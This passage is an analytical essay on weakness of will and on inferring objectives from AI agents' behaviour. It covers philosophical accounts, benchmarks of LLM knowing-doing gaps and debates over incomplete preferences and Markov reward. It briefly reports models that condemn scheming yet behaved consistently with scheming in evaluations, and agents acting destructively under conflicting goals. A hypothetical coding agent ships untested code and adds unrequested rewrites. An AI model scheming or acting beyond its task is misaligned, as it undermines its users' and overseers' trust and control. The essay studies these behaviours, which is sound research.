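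In *habitual* weakness of will, a familiar situation has changed in an important way. Haas uses Davidson's example of a man in bed who remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges it better to stay in bed but gets up to brush them anyway, because the habit has worked so well in the past. A coding agent with a similar design might have shipped hundreds of successful patches to small projects. When it moves to the payments service, it might conclude that it should test its patch there and still ship it untested. In *pruning-based* weakness, a very attractive option makes the hardwired system cut the alternatives out of deliberation. Haas thinks this explains Austin's example of calmly taking a second helping.

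If Haas is right, weakness of will doesn't require several objectives. The habitual and deliberative systems can both estimate the same reward, and the habitual system's estimate may be out of date. In the terms used earlier, the fault then lies in the planner. Haas expects experience of the bad results to correct such habits, whereas an agent with a second objective would have no reason to stop pursuing it.

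In a standard test for habits, experimenters train rats to press a lever for a reward, then make the reward unpleasant by pairing it with a noxious substance. Moderately trained rats stop pressing, but rats with much longer training keep pressing, which suggests that they no longer take the outcome into account. Agnes Moors, another contributor to The Brains Blog, warns that such behaviour may serve a different goal. For example, someone who keeps eating when full may be trying to relieve stress. She thinks most weak-willed behaviour results from competing goals, and cites five failed attempts to demonstrate habit learning in people.

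Zina Ward objects that accounts like Haas's count too much as weakness of will. If I mean to drive to a friend's party but drive to work on autopilot, habit has overruled deliberation, but I am absent-minded, not weak-willed. An observer would therefore also need evidence that the agent had its better judgement in mind when it acted.

### When the act is wiser than the judgement

Nomy Arpaly denies that acting against one's best judgement is always irrational. In a 2000 paper, she describes Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. Emily's talents don't suit the subject and she is increasingly restless and unhappy, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but in line with most of her other beliefs and desires. Arpaly concludes that Emily would be quitting rationally without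 knowing it, because "an agent's best judgment is just another belief".

Defenders of the traditional view can agree that Emily was right to quit and still fault how she came to do it, because she thought the balance of reasons favoured staying and ignored that conclusion.

That dispute is about whether Emily deserves criticism, and an observer who wants to infer an objective can accept Arpaly's point without settling it. An act that conflicts with a judgement isn't automatically a mistake, because the judgement may not reflect the true objective. If the coding agent repeats the standard advice to test first, but everything it has found in the repository suggests that the tests are obsolete, shipping the patch may reflect its objective better than its plan does.

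The table shows what each account assumes about motivation and which observations would favour it.

| Account | Divided motivation or one ranking? | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | One ranking, distorted by nearness | Lapses stop when the agent sees an accurate comparison as it chooses |
| Hare | One ranking, which free acts reveal | The agent's "ought" follows common opinion but never guides its acts, or the agent was unable to comply |
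| Davidson | One ranking in 1970; a divided mind in 1982 | The agent's full list of reasons favours the tests, but it draws its final conclusion from one reason for the patch |
| Watson | Divided: desire defeats judgement | The agent keeps judging the tests best, tries to run them and fails, even with strong incentives |
| Mele | Divided: motivation differs from evaluation | The judgement stays the same, but the act changes with nearness or attention |
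| Holton | Either will do; a resolution must give way to an inclination | The agent resolves to resist a particular inclination, then gives in to it without a good new reason |
| Levy (judgement shift) | One ranking that changes | After a sign of reward, the agent's judgement changes before it acts |
| Ainslie | One ranking at a time, but present and future selves conflict | The agent resists when it treats the choice as a precedent and lapses when it finds an exception |
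| Haas | Divided between decision systems, possibly with one reward | The agent judges correctly that the situation has changed, acts as before, and improves with experience |
| Arpaly | Either will do | The act fits the agent's other beliefs and desires better than its judgement does |

### Epistemic akrasia in an artificial agent

Some philosophers think belief has its own form of akrasia. An agent is *epistemically akratic* if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify it. Jonathan Adler argues that this can't happen. He says a person can still have a desire after judging that they shouldn't act on it, but can't keep a belief while seeing the evidence against it as decisive.

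In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an artificial agent could be epistemically akratic and still be working well. In the main example, an agent inspects a software library and correctly reasons that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a specific error. The warning happens to be wrong in this case. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

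The obvious remedy is a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. The best defence of this rule is practical, since an agent whose warnings are usually right, and who can't tell which ones are wrong, will do better by always giving way than by always holding firm. The crucial premise is what Agolli calls *No Discrimination*, that an agent can't distinguish accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always giving way. This is plausible if an agent can't be sensitive to an error that its self-assessment has missed. But the process that decides which conclusions an artificial agent keeps might use an internal signal that its self-assessment can't access. There is some evidence for parts of this picture in language models, but Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current system fits all of it.

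Suppose the agent receives 1,000 warnings. Its reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. It gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a defective conclusion, and gets nothing for giving one up. It scores 0 if it gives up every conclusion and 100 − 900 = −800 if it keeps them all. Suppose also that the internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

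The self-assessment is made without access to the signal, but it uses other information, such as the result of a fallible check. In Agolli's example, it approves 39 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 38 of those 39 are sound. It rejects the other 101, so the agent is akratic in keeping them. Of these, 57 are sound and 44 are defective, so letting the self-assessment veto conclusions would lower the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but it does badly on these 101 because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal suggests that the reasoning was sound. The disagreements therefore include most of the self-assessment's mistakes.

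An akratic agent isn't necessarily incompetent, because it can ignore its self-assessment selectively. In an invented example, the agent keeps 95% of the sound conclusions that its self-assessment rejects and only 5% of the defective ones. The example shows only that such an agent is possible. Another agent could show the same conflict because it is stubborn. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, and the agent should give it up but keeps it anyway.

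Contradictory answers to two prompts aren't enough to show that a system is in either state. The conclusion counts as a belief only if the agent reasons from it and acts on it, and the negative assessment has to affect how the agent qualifies or checks that conclusion. Agolli suggests changing the internal signal and the evaluator's record separately. If the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds, changing the signal should affect which conclusions it keeps but not its assessment. Changing the evaluator's record should affect its assessment but not which conclusions it keeps, at least where the signal is strong.

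The agent should still take the negative assessment into account when it acts. Suppose a check deducts 0.2 points and reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and reports score the same way as kept conclusions. Reporting one of the 101 disputed conclusions without a check gains about 0.13 points on average, while checking it first gains about 0.36. For the 39 approved conclusions, reporting without a check is better, gaining 0.95 points compared with 0.77. The agent should therefore keep believing the disputed conclusions but check them before reporting them. Agolli adds that a negative assessment may also be a decisive reason to postpone an irreversible action. By the same reasoning, the coding agent might be right to keep believing that its patch works but wrong to ship it untested.

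Agolli cites Arpaly's argument as the practical precedent, but the worked example would be hard to extend from belief to action. We can score an agent's conclusions by checking whether its reasoning was sound. To score its acts the same way, we would need to know its objective, which the observer is trying to infer.

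## Testing whether an AI system acts against its own judgement

Suppose the coding agent writes that the tests should come first, then ships the patch untested. To show that it acted against its own judgement, an observer has to establish that it judged shipping this patch to be worse than running the tests, that it still judged so when it shipped, that it had the same information when it judged and when it acted, and that it could have run the tests. Alfred Mele calls such cases "strict akratic action", and David Pears calls them "last-ditch akrasia" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Weakness of Will*).

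### Other explanations for a mismatch

If the agent no longer held the judgement when it acted, it had changed its mind. An agent biased towards the present can do this without learning anything new.

If the agent couldn't have run the tests, the mismatch between its judgement and its action is due to inability. This can look strange in a language model, which might describe the right command perfectly and still get it wrong every time it tries to issue the command.

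The agent may also have written the sentence without making any judgement, because engineers usually write such sentences or because its trainers rewarded it for writing them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a 2023 finding by Simmons that language models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity the prompt suggests. If an agent's statement changes with its audience, it is poor evidence of a judgement that guides the agent's actions.

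Finally, one process may produce what the system says and another what it does. In Agolli's agent, for example, the self-assessment can't use the signal that helps decide which conclusions the agent keeps. Agolli recommends giving the self-assessment access to that signal. Similarly, the process that selects the coding agent's commands may have learned that this repository's tests never catch anything, while the process that writes its plans has not.

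### Knowing the answer and doing something else

*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) introduces the *Akrasia Benchmark*, 132 questions about basic facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. A model first answers each question in plain form (the *baseline*). It then answers a reworded version (*synonym*), the same question after about 250 tokens of filler (*temporal*), and a version that pushes it towards a wrong answer (*temptation*). For a question about the capital of France, the push might be "Many people say it's London", a multiple-choice decoy, or "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts an akratic slip when a model gets the baseline right and a later version wrong.

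The three models in the main results repeated the right answer at least 98% of the time after rewording or filler. Under temptation, the figure was 96–97% for Qwen2.5 7B, 94–96% for GPT-4o-mini and 83–88% for Llama 3.1 8B. At the most random sampling setting, Llama repeated the right answer 99% of the time after "many people say" prompts, but only 80% of the time after decoys and 70% after leading questions.

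The synonym and temporal prompts are a good control because they show that the models rarely give wrong answers unless the prompt pushes them to. But the benchmark tests factual answers, so it involves no act that the model judges to be worse. A model that switches to London may have changed its belief, since what many people say is some evidence, or it may have misread the double negative. Yang calls the method coarse and preliminary.

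Yang also asked eleven models whether, all things considered, scheming is the best course of action, and all eleven said no. Some of them had behaved in ways consistent with scheming in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, and Yang sees this as strong evidence of akrasia. I don't think it is, because a model that condemns scheming in general may not consider its current action scheming, or may think the case could be an exception. Claude Opus 4's answer allowed for rare exceptions, such as protecting vulnerable people.

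Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, come closer to a test of akrasia, because their model reasoned and acted in the same response. It had 50 turns to press buttons with unknown average payoffs, and had to balance trying new buttons against pressing ones that had paid well. A standard rule for this, called *upper confidence bound* (UCB), gives each button the score

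x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the button's average payoff so far, n is how often the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is unlimited for an untried button, so the rule tries every button before repeating any.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Yet even after a correct calculation, it took the *greedy* action 58% of the time, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried, and the optimal action only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.)

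The timing and information are about as good as they could be, since the model does the calculation immediately before it acts. It also pressed the right button some of the time, so it wasn't simply unable to. The evidence is weaker on judgement, because calculating that a button scores highest under a rule someone else supplied isn't the same as judging it the best button to press. The model may have followed only half of the instruction, by calculating the scores but not acting on them.

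Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning that led to high payoffs. Both versions lost less reward than before. The 2B version tried about 12% more of the buttons and became less likely to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history. An extra reward for each button it tried for the first time raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows what they call the *knowing-doing gap*, but they measured that gap directly on the 27B model, and these training results come from the smaller ones. The improvement also doesn't show whether training corrected a bad habit or gave the model a new objective, since a reward for trying new buttons makes trying them worthwhile in itself.

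### Stated values and chosen actions

Other studies compare the values a model states with the actions it chooses. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values in 132 contexts, each pairing one of twelve countries with one of eleven topics, such as health or religion. In one task, a model said how far it agreed with a value. In the other, it chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The dataset contains 14,784 such actions. In one written for social power, the speaker chooses the family's health care provider and makes sure everyone complies.

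The researchers measured the match with an F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action disagreed in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%, not the roughly half that its score might suggest. F1 ignores matches in one of the two categories, and here that appears to be the common one, in which the model endorsed a value and chose the action expressing it. The mismatches ran in both directions, 729 one way and 415 the other.

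In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote five multiple-choice questions for each. Every option in a question expressed a different one of ten basic values. Ten models and 55 people answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about values, and 47 of the people passed the attention checks. The correlation between the values respondents endorsed and the values their choices expressed averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

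Each of these correlations is based on only ten values, and the models' choices were so alike (pairwise correlations of 0.99 or more) that ten models provide little more evidence than one. The two measures also cover different things, since a model can rate tradition as unimportant in general and still rate the traditional option as the best advice for a particular family.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told four models either to pick the option that best fitted a given value or to answer as a person who strongly held it. The models picked the matching option 88.7% of the time under the first instruction and somewhat less often under the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell by up to 6.6%. The researchers describe this as knowing which option fits the value but being unwilling to choose it. But a person who cares a lot about achievement doesn't choose it every time, so the lower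 scores might also come from good impersonation.

In both studies, the models judged and acted in separate queries, nothing tempted them to act against their judgement, and they "acted" only by picking a description. Wang and colleagues object to this last feature in a different study, which drew its supposedly revealed preferences from a hypothetical trolley case. They instead made models carry out the tasks they picked.

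Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, also measured what the models believed. For each patient in four simplified diagnosis problems, a model estimated the probability p of a disease. In a separate query, it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive, and ruling the disease out has an expected cost of p·c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a missed case. Leaving deferral aside, the model should diagnose when

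p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a model's answers rate a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose whenever the probability of disease is above about 9%. If it diagnoses only above 25%, its choices imply that a missed case is three times as bad.

The researchers fitted these costs to the models' choices with the Boltzmann formula and also asked the models to state them. Across GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, the stated costs predicted only 24–60% of decisions, while the fitted costs matched 61–82%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match those same decisions. The gap was large for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting (28% against 82%) but very small for Llama (60% against 61%).

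This is good evidence that some models describe their own trade-offs badly. But a model that states the wrong numbers hasn't necessarily done anything it thought was wrong. The models also had trouble when the researchers told them which costs to use. Their choices usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they shifted the wrong way. This suggests that turning stated costs into decisions depends partly on ability.

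### Judging and acting in the same situation

The best of these tests is Reblitz-Richardson's, which includes the case of Dana and the hospital waiting times. It has 248 main scenarios with five kinds of pressure, such as loyalty to a group or a shortcut that breaks a rule. The model judges each scenario in the third person, then acts in it 32 times as the person concerned, with the same facts and options. Every scenario has a matching version without the pressure. The model also acts under an explicit order to break the rule, to check that the method can detect a gap between judgement and action.

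In 19% of the scenarios selected because the pressure seemed to affect it, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct usually took an action it had judged wrong. The rate was 10% in the twin scenarios, where the model had nothing to gain, and 58% when it was under orders. About half of the apparent weakness therefore remained when there was nothing to gain. The difference from the twins was barely distinguishable from zero when Reblitz-Richardson counted the scenarios where the model usually took the action, but clearer when measured from the probabilities the model gave each option. The difference in probabilities grew when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios where the model's judgement survived rewording. It should have shrunk if it came from unreliable judgements.

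Of the five models tested, only OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear excess across all the scenarios. Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same Llama base model, showed none, so the difference comes from what developers do after the initial training.

The model could reason before giving its judgement, but had to act by answering with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let Llama-3.1 think about what was at stake before acting, its probability of choosing the wrong act was about 30% of what it was after a neutral writing task of the same length. Without the pressure, thinking first reduced the probability by about the same proportion. Much of the conflict may therefore be between a considered answer and a hasty one, in which case the model did not have its judgement in mind when it acted.

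In another set of 264 scenarios, following a written approval rule lets someone come to harm. Thinking about the stakes still made the models less likely to break the rule to protect that person. Their apparent moral judgement in the main scenarios may therefore be partly a learned preference for whatever the written rule requires.

Reblitz-Richardson's simplest explanation is that training teaches models to pursue whatever goal the prompt gives them. Both the actor and the judge read the sentence about Dana's bonus, but it gives only the actor a goal. If this explanation is right, the two queries contain the same facts but set different objectives, so neither answer has to go against the model's judgement at the time it answers.

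### How much a gap can show

An AI system's judgements and actions can disagree because of noise alone. If the coding agent favours the tests 90% of the time when it judges and 90% of the time when it acts, with independent errors, the two will disagree in 18% of runs, even though acting makes it no more likely to choose the patch. Strakhov and Claude (2025), whom Reblitz-Richardson cites, found that 47.6% of 351 choices by nine models reversed between a theoretical question and an action. But they sampled each answer only once and didn't measure how often repeating a question would change the answer.

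A conflict of objectives should keep pushing an AI system's choices in one direction, whereas random errors go both ways. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how such a conflict might arise in an AI that combines a planning module with trained instincts. Training should gradually shift control to the planner, but the system might still sometimes follow its instincts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents, and that models that score well on moral judgement can act destructively when goals conflict. If an agent keeps praising tests but shipping untested patches, it becomes hard to believe that each case is a random error.

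I think this is right about repeated gaps in one direction, except that unequal noise can also produce them. Suppose the agent favours the tests 98% of the time when it judges carefully and 80% of the time when it acts in haste. It will then praise the tests but ship the patch in about 20% of runs, and do the reverse in fewer than 2%. However, this kind of noise can't make the agent act against its usual judgement more than half the time, and there is no reason to expect the resulting gap to grow with the temptation.

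A learned statement or a habit can pass both of those checks, but a second objective also makes the agent's behaviour flexible. If the coding agent also pursues speed, it should skip the tests when they are slow, run them when they are quick, and find other ways to save time when it can't ship the patch. An agent with only a habit of shipping would ship the patch however long the tests took.

### A test for the coding agent

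The observer can let the agent work until it has written the patch and knows how long the tests take, then copy the run. Every copy has exactly the same information, which is an advantage over experiments on people. Some copies only choose. Others first say which option is best in this case, with "equally good" and "it depends" allowed, then choose, then answer again before they see any result. If a copy says both times that running the tests is best but ships the patch without running them, it is hard to argue that it had changed its mind. Comparing the two groups' choices shows whether asking the question affects the choice.

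The observer orders some copies of the agent to run the tests, to check that they can. The observer gives other copies good evidence that the tests are obsolete, which ought to change their answer if the agent's statement reflects a judgement. The observer also checks whether the agent acts on its judgement elsewhere, for example by warning the user that a patch is untested.

The temptation must not give the agent a good reason to change its choice. If the observer makes the tests slower, shipping the patch without them may become the better choice. It is safer to vary when the agent sees a "task complete" message. In one condition, the message appears immediately if the agent ships the patch, but later if it runs the tests. In the other, the message appears at that later time whichever option the agent chooses. The timing doesn't affect the user or the code, so the agent's judgement should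 stay the same. With 200 runs in each condition, a difference of 15 percentage points in how often the agent skips the tests would be clear.

Finally, before the agent writes the patch, the observer offers it a setting that blocks untested code but adds a short delay. As a control, the observer also offers a useless setting with the same delay. The table shows the pattern to expect from an agent that often says "tests" but ships the patch.

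| Diagnosis | What the agent says | Effect of an immediate "task complete" | Response to the blocking setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed judgement | "Tests" in the plan, "patch" around the moment of acting | Changes the judgement and the act together | Pays for it if it foresees the change |
| Inability | "Tests", and it fails to run them even under orders | None | With the setting on, it still doesn't run the tests |
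| Learned statement | "Tests", even if they are obsolete, and it gives the user no warning | Can change the act but not the words | Praises the setting but doesn't pay for it |
| Separate process | "Tests", for reasons that affect its words but not its acts | Can change the act but not the words | Depends on which process makes this choice |
| Akratic choice | "Tests" before and after the act, for reasons that also guide its other acts | Makes it ship more often, with the same judgement | Pays for it if it foresees giving in |

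As with present bias, a refusal to pay is ambiguous. Separate processes and akratic choice are also hard to tell apart, and on Haas's account of weak will they can be the same thing. In practice, they differ in whether the judgement normally guides what the agent does. If new evidence about the tests changes the agent's acts when the message is delayed but not when it is immediate, then the judgement guided those acts until the message became immediate.

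Suppose the agent says it should run the tests in 95% of runs in both conditions, but ships the patch in 8% of runs when the message is delayed and 60% when it is immediate. Suppose it also gives something up to get the blocking setting, and runs the tests when ordered to. I would call that akratic. It still wouldn't prove that the agent has two objectives, because a single reward function could produce the same pattern if the agent judged by long-run value but a process that gave less weight to later rewards chose its commands.

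## Deciding whether one scalar objective is enough

Competing objectives can't explain a dominated choice. For example, the coding agent adds the unrequested rewrite to its quick patch even though all three of its standards favour the plain patch. No positive weights on those standards can explain this choice, even if the weights change during the session. Nor can it be explained by supposing that the agent follows one standard at random each time.

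The remaining explanations are an objective missing from the list (such as tidy code), a mistake, or a false belief that the bug is in the neighbouring module. An agent that likes tidy code should also tidy when there is no bug to fix. An agent with the false belief should leave the module alone once it sees an error report that points elsewhere. If neither happens, a mistake is the most likely explanation.

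A conflict between known objectives can explain why an agent trades some speed for some correctness, but not why it gives up both in a single choice and gets nothing in return. Over a sequence of choices, however, such a conflict can leave the agent with less of both and nothing in return.

### Options the agent doesn't rank

A scalar objective scores everything with a single number, so it ranks any two options or makes them exactly equal. An agent with two standards might do neither. Suppose the coding agent cares about speed and correctness but has no rate for trading one against the other. A neat patch scores 5 for speed and 2 for correctness, a rough patch scores 4 and 1, and running the full tests scores 1 and 5. The agent prefers the neat patch to the rough one, which is worse on both counts, but has no preference between the tests and either patch. Its preferences are *incomplete*,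 meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

The observer can tell an unranked pair from an equal one by slightly improving one of the options, which philosophers call sweetening it. If the rough patch and the tests were exactly equal, the agent would prefer any improved version of the patch to the tests. The neat patch is an improvement on the rough one, yet the agent still doesn't prefer it to the tests. No utility function can reproduce this by treating unranked options as equal, because it would need U(neat) = U(tests) = U(rough) but also U(neat) > U(rough).

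This might lead the agent to split its choices evenly between the tests and either patch, but almost always choose the neat patch over the rough one. A Boltzmann-rational agent couldn't produce that pattern. If it picked the neat patch over the rough one 95% of the time, and valued the tests exactly halfway between the two, it would pick the neat patch over the tests, and the tests over the rough patch, about 81% of the time. But an agent with one ranking could come close to an even split between the tests and each patch if its judgements of the tests were much noisier than its judgements of the patches.

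The observer can separate these explanations by improving the patch in several steps. If the system has one noisy ranking, the share of choices going to the patch should rise from the first step. If the ranking has a real gap, that share should stay near one half for a while, then jump once the patch beats the tests on correctness too. A shallow rise is easy to mistake for a flat line, so this takes many runs.

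Suppose the agent plans to ship the neat patch, and someone offers to swap that plan for the tests. Its preferences don't rule this out, so it accepts. Someone then offers to swap the tests for the rough patch, and it accepts that too. It ends up with the rough patch when it could have kept the neat one, which is better by both its standards. If it tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, this happens one time in four.

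The earlier money pump worked because the agent preferred each option it switched to. Here the agent's preferences contain no cycle, and they permit each swap without requiring it. The same gap in its preferences can also make the agent miss a gain. Suppose it starts with the rough patch and can swap it for the tests, then swap the tests for the neat patch. If it declines the first swap, it never gets the neat patch.

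### Do incomplete preferences lead to dominated outcomes?

People often argue that capable agents will act as if they maximise a single utility function, because any other agent would sometimes choose a dominated sequence of actions. If this *coherence argument* works, an observer has good reason to expect one scalar objective in a capable system before looking at any data.

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a counterexample in which an agent keeps what it has unless the alternative is better. Wentworth describes this agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. For the coding agent, one member ranks options by speed and the other by correctness. The speed member vetoes the swap from the neat patch to the tests, so the agent never reaches the rough patch. A committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided the preferences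 contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed, called the *order dimension*, is two here.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but in general has no utility function. Past trades redistribute wealth among the traders, and this changes which trades the market as a whole will accept next, even if prices return to where they were.

Wentworth changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where he and David Lorell argue that the committee can do better by its own standards if its members sign a contract. Suppose the coding agent faces 300 jobs. In 100, it holds the rough patch and can swap it for the tests. In the other 200, it holds the tests and can swap them for the neat patch. The speed member vetoes every swap of the first kind, and the correctness member vetoes every swap of the second, so the agent finishes with 100 rough patches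 and 200 runs of the tests.

Under the contract, the speed member gives up its veto on the first kind of swap. The correctness member tosses a coin once, at the start, and gives up its veto on the second kind if the coin lands heads. On average, the agent now finishes with 100 neat patches and 200 test runs. The number of test runs hasn't changed, but every rough patch has become a neat one. The speed total rises from 600 to 700, and the correctness total rises from 1,100 to 1,200.

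After the coin toss, one scale fits the agent's preferences. If the coin lands heads, the agent ranks the neat patch first, then the tests, then the rough patch. If it lands tails, the neat patch and the tests tie for first. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences like these are unstable, because an agent that can bind itself has a reason to complete them. They present the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, and list several gaps. For example, the argument assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

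The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the coherence argument itself. He examined the theorems cited for it and found that none of them proves what the argument needs. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, one of which is completeness. It doesn't involve dominated sequences. Another family of results, the Dutch book arguments, constrains an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

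Sequences like the coding agent's two swaps provide a separate argument for completeness, but Thornley thinks a simple policy defeats it. The agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the neat patch for the tests, it won't swap the tests for the rough patch. It loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses, because it never preferred the rough patch to the tests.

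Thornley responds similarly to Wentworth and Lorell's argument. An agent that foresees the offer of the neat patch can accept the tests first, so it gains nothing from the contract. An agent that can't see that far ahead has no reason of its own to sign. Wentworth replies that real agents often expect further offers without knowing which ones, and that Thornley's policy itself gradually completes the agent's preferences, since each choice rules out later ones. Thornley answers that the agent can weigh uncertain offers by their probabilities, and that completing the ranking might take a very long time or never happen. He accepts that a designer who looks ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent might give it complete preferences, but this helps only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others.

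*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves theorems that support Thornley's side of the dispute. Under its rule, the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, then excludes any that is worse than a plan that was available earlier. After the coding agent's first swap, keeping the tests and switching to the rough patch both look acceptable, but the rule excludes switching because shipping the rough patch is worse than shipping the neat one, which the agent could have done at the start.

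Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a dominated plan, even if it makes a new plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices and works backwards doesn't need that condition, but it still needs the rule, because working backwards with the usual standard for incomplete preferences can lead to a dominated outcome.

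The theorems also address the worry that such an agent ends up with a complete ranking in practice. Petersen describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. Unforeseen options may make the agent's preferences more complete, though Petersen proves a permanent limit on how far this goes.

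The table compares four rules for the coding agent. In both sequences, the rough patch is the dominated outcome.

| Rule when options are unranked | Neat patch, then offers of the tests and the rough patch | Rough patch, then offers of the tests and the neat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each offer | May end with the rough patch | May end with the rough patch |
| Keep the current option | Keeps the neat patch | Keeps the rough patch |
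| Refuse anything worse than an option already turned down, without looking ahead | Ends with the neat patch or the tests | May end with the rough patch |
| Petersen's rule, knowing which offers will come | Ends with the neat patch or the tests | Ends with the neat patch or the tests |

Under all four rules, no utility function captures the agent's preferences among the three options, and those preferences never force it into a loss, because they contain no cycle. The agent's rule determines whether it actually ends up with a dominated outcome and whether it would gain from completing its preferences. Thornley and Petersen are therefore right that avoiding dominated sequences doesn't require a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell are also right that a short-sighted committee misses available gains, and that whatever trains or designs it might remove the gaps in its preferences.

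If the coding agent swaps its way down to the rough patch, it may be handling unranked options badly rather than wanting rough patches. An agent that never does this may still have incomplete preferences, along with a good rule for choosing between unranked options. Petersen's mule is also a reason to restart the agent between choices, since several consistent steps in one session may all come from a single arbitrary decision.

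### What a scalar Markov reward can express

Most of the methods described so far infer a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the current state and action. Some behaviour is easy to describe but doesn't fit any such reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a reward function can make a chosen set of policies optimal and every other policy worse. One of their examples resembles XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose the coding agent alternates between front-end and back-end jobs, and its owner wants it to run the tests for one kind of job and ship a patch for the other, but doesn't mind which is which.

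Let T₁ and P₁ be the total rewards that come from always testing or always patching front-end jobs, and T₂ and P₂ the same for back-end jobs. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a value of M, then

T₁ + P₂ = P₁ + T₂ = M.

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives T₁ + T₂ + P₁ + P₂ = 2M. This sum is also the combined value of testing everything and patching everything. Neither can be worth more than M, so each must be worth exactly M. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal as well.

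If the agent always tests the front end and patches the back end, a single scalar objective can explain its behavior, because some reward function trivially fits any fixed policy. The problem appears when the agent chooses a policy at the start of each session and sometimes tests only the front end, sometimes only the back end. If it were indifferent among all four policies and picked one at random, it would test everything or nothing in half its sessions. Ten sessions in a row without either would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening.

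Even then, the observer may not need a second objective. If the state records what the agent did on the previous job, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite is enough. (This is redescription by history, so the observer should check separately that the agent responds to what it did before.)

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one decreased as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Their algorithm efficiently decides whether a suitable reward function exists and constructs one if it does. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any one function working in all of them. An observer who fits one reward function to the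 coding agent's behaviour in its old job and another to its behaviour on the payments service could therefore get two good fits, even if no single reward function explains its behaviour in both.

Adding dimensions to the reward makes it more expressive. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as acceptable if its total on each dimension reaches a minimum. For the XOR task, each test run gives 1 on the first dimension, which must total at least 2, and −1 on the second, which must total at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing everything gives totals of 10 and −10, which fails the second minimum, and testing nothing gives 0 and 0, which fails the first. Testing only one kind of job gives about 5 and −5, which meets both.

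An objective with several dimensions can in general separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, as long as the policies are deterministic and differ in what the agent actually does. But it may need as many dimensions as there are unacceptable policies. With that many dimensions, an observer can describe almost any set of behaviours, so a good fit isn't much evidence that the agent has many objectives.

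### Combining several rewards

An observer may already know that an agent cares about several rewards and need to decide whether a single scalar reward could replace them. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a scalar Markov reward in the same environment can rank all policies as the agent does only if the agent in effect adds its rewards together with fixed weights. Apart from some degenerate cases, no such reward exists for an agent that maximises the smallest of its rewards, or for one that maximises one reward subject to a minimum for another.

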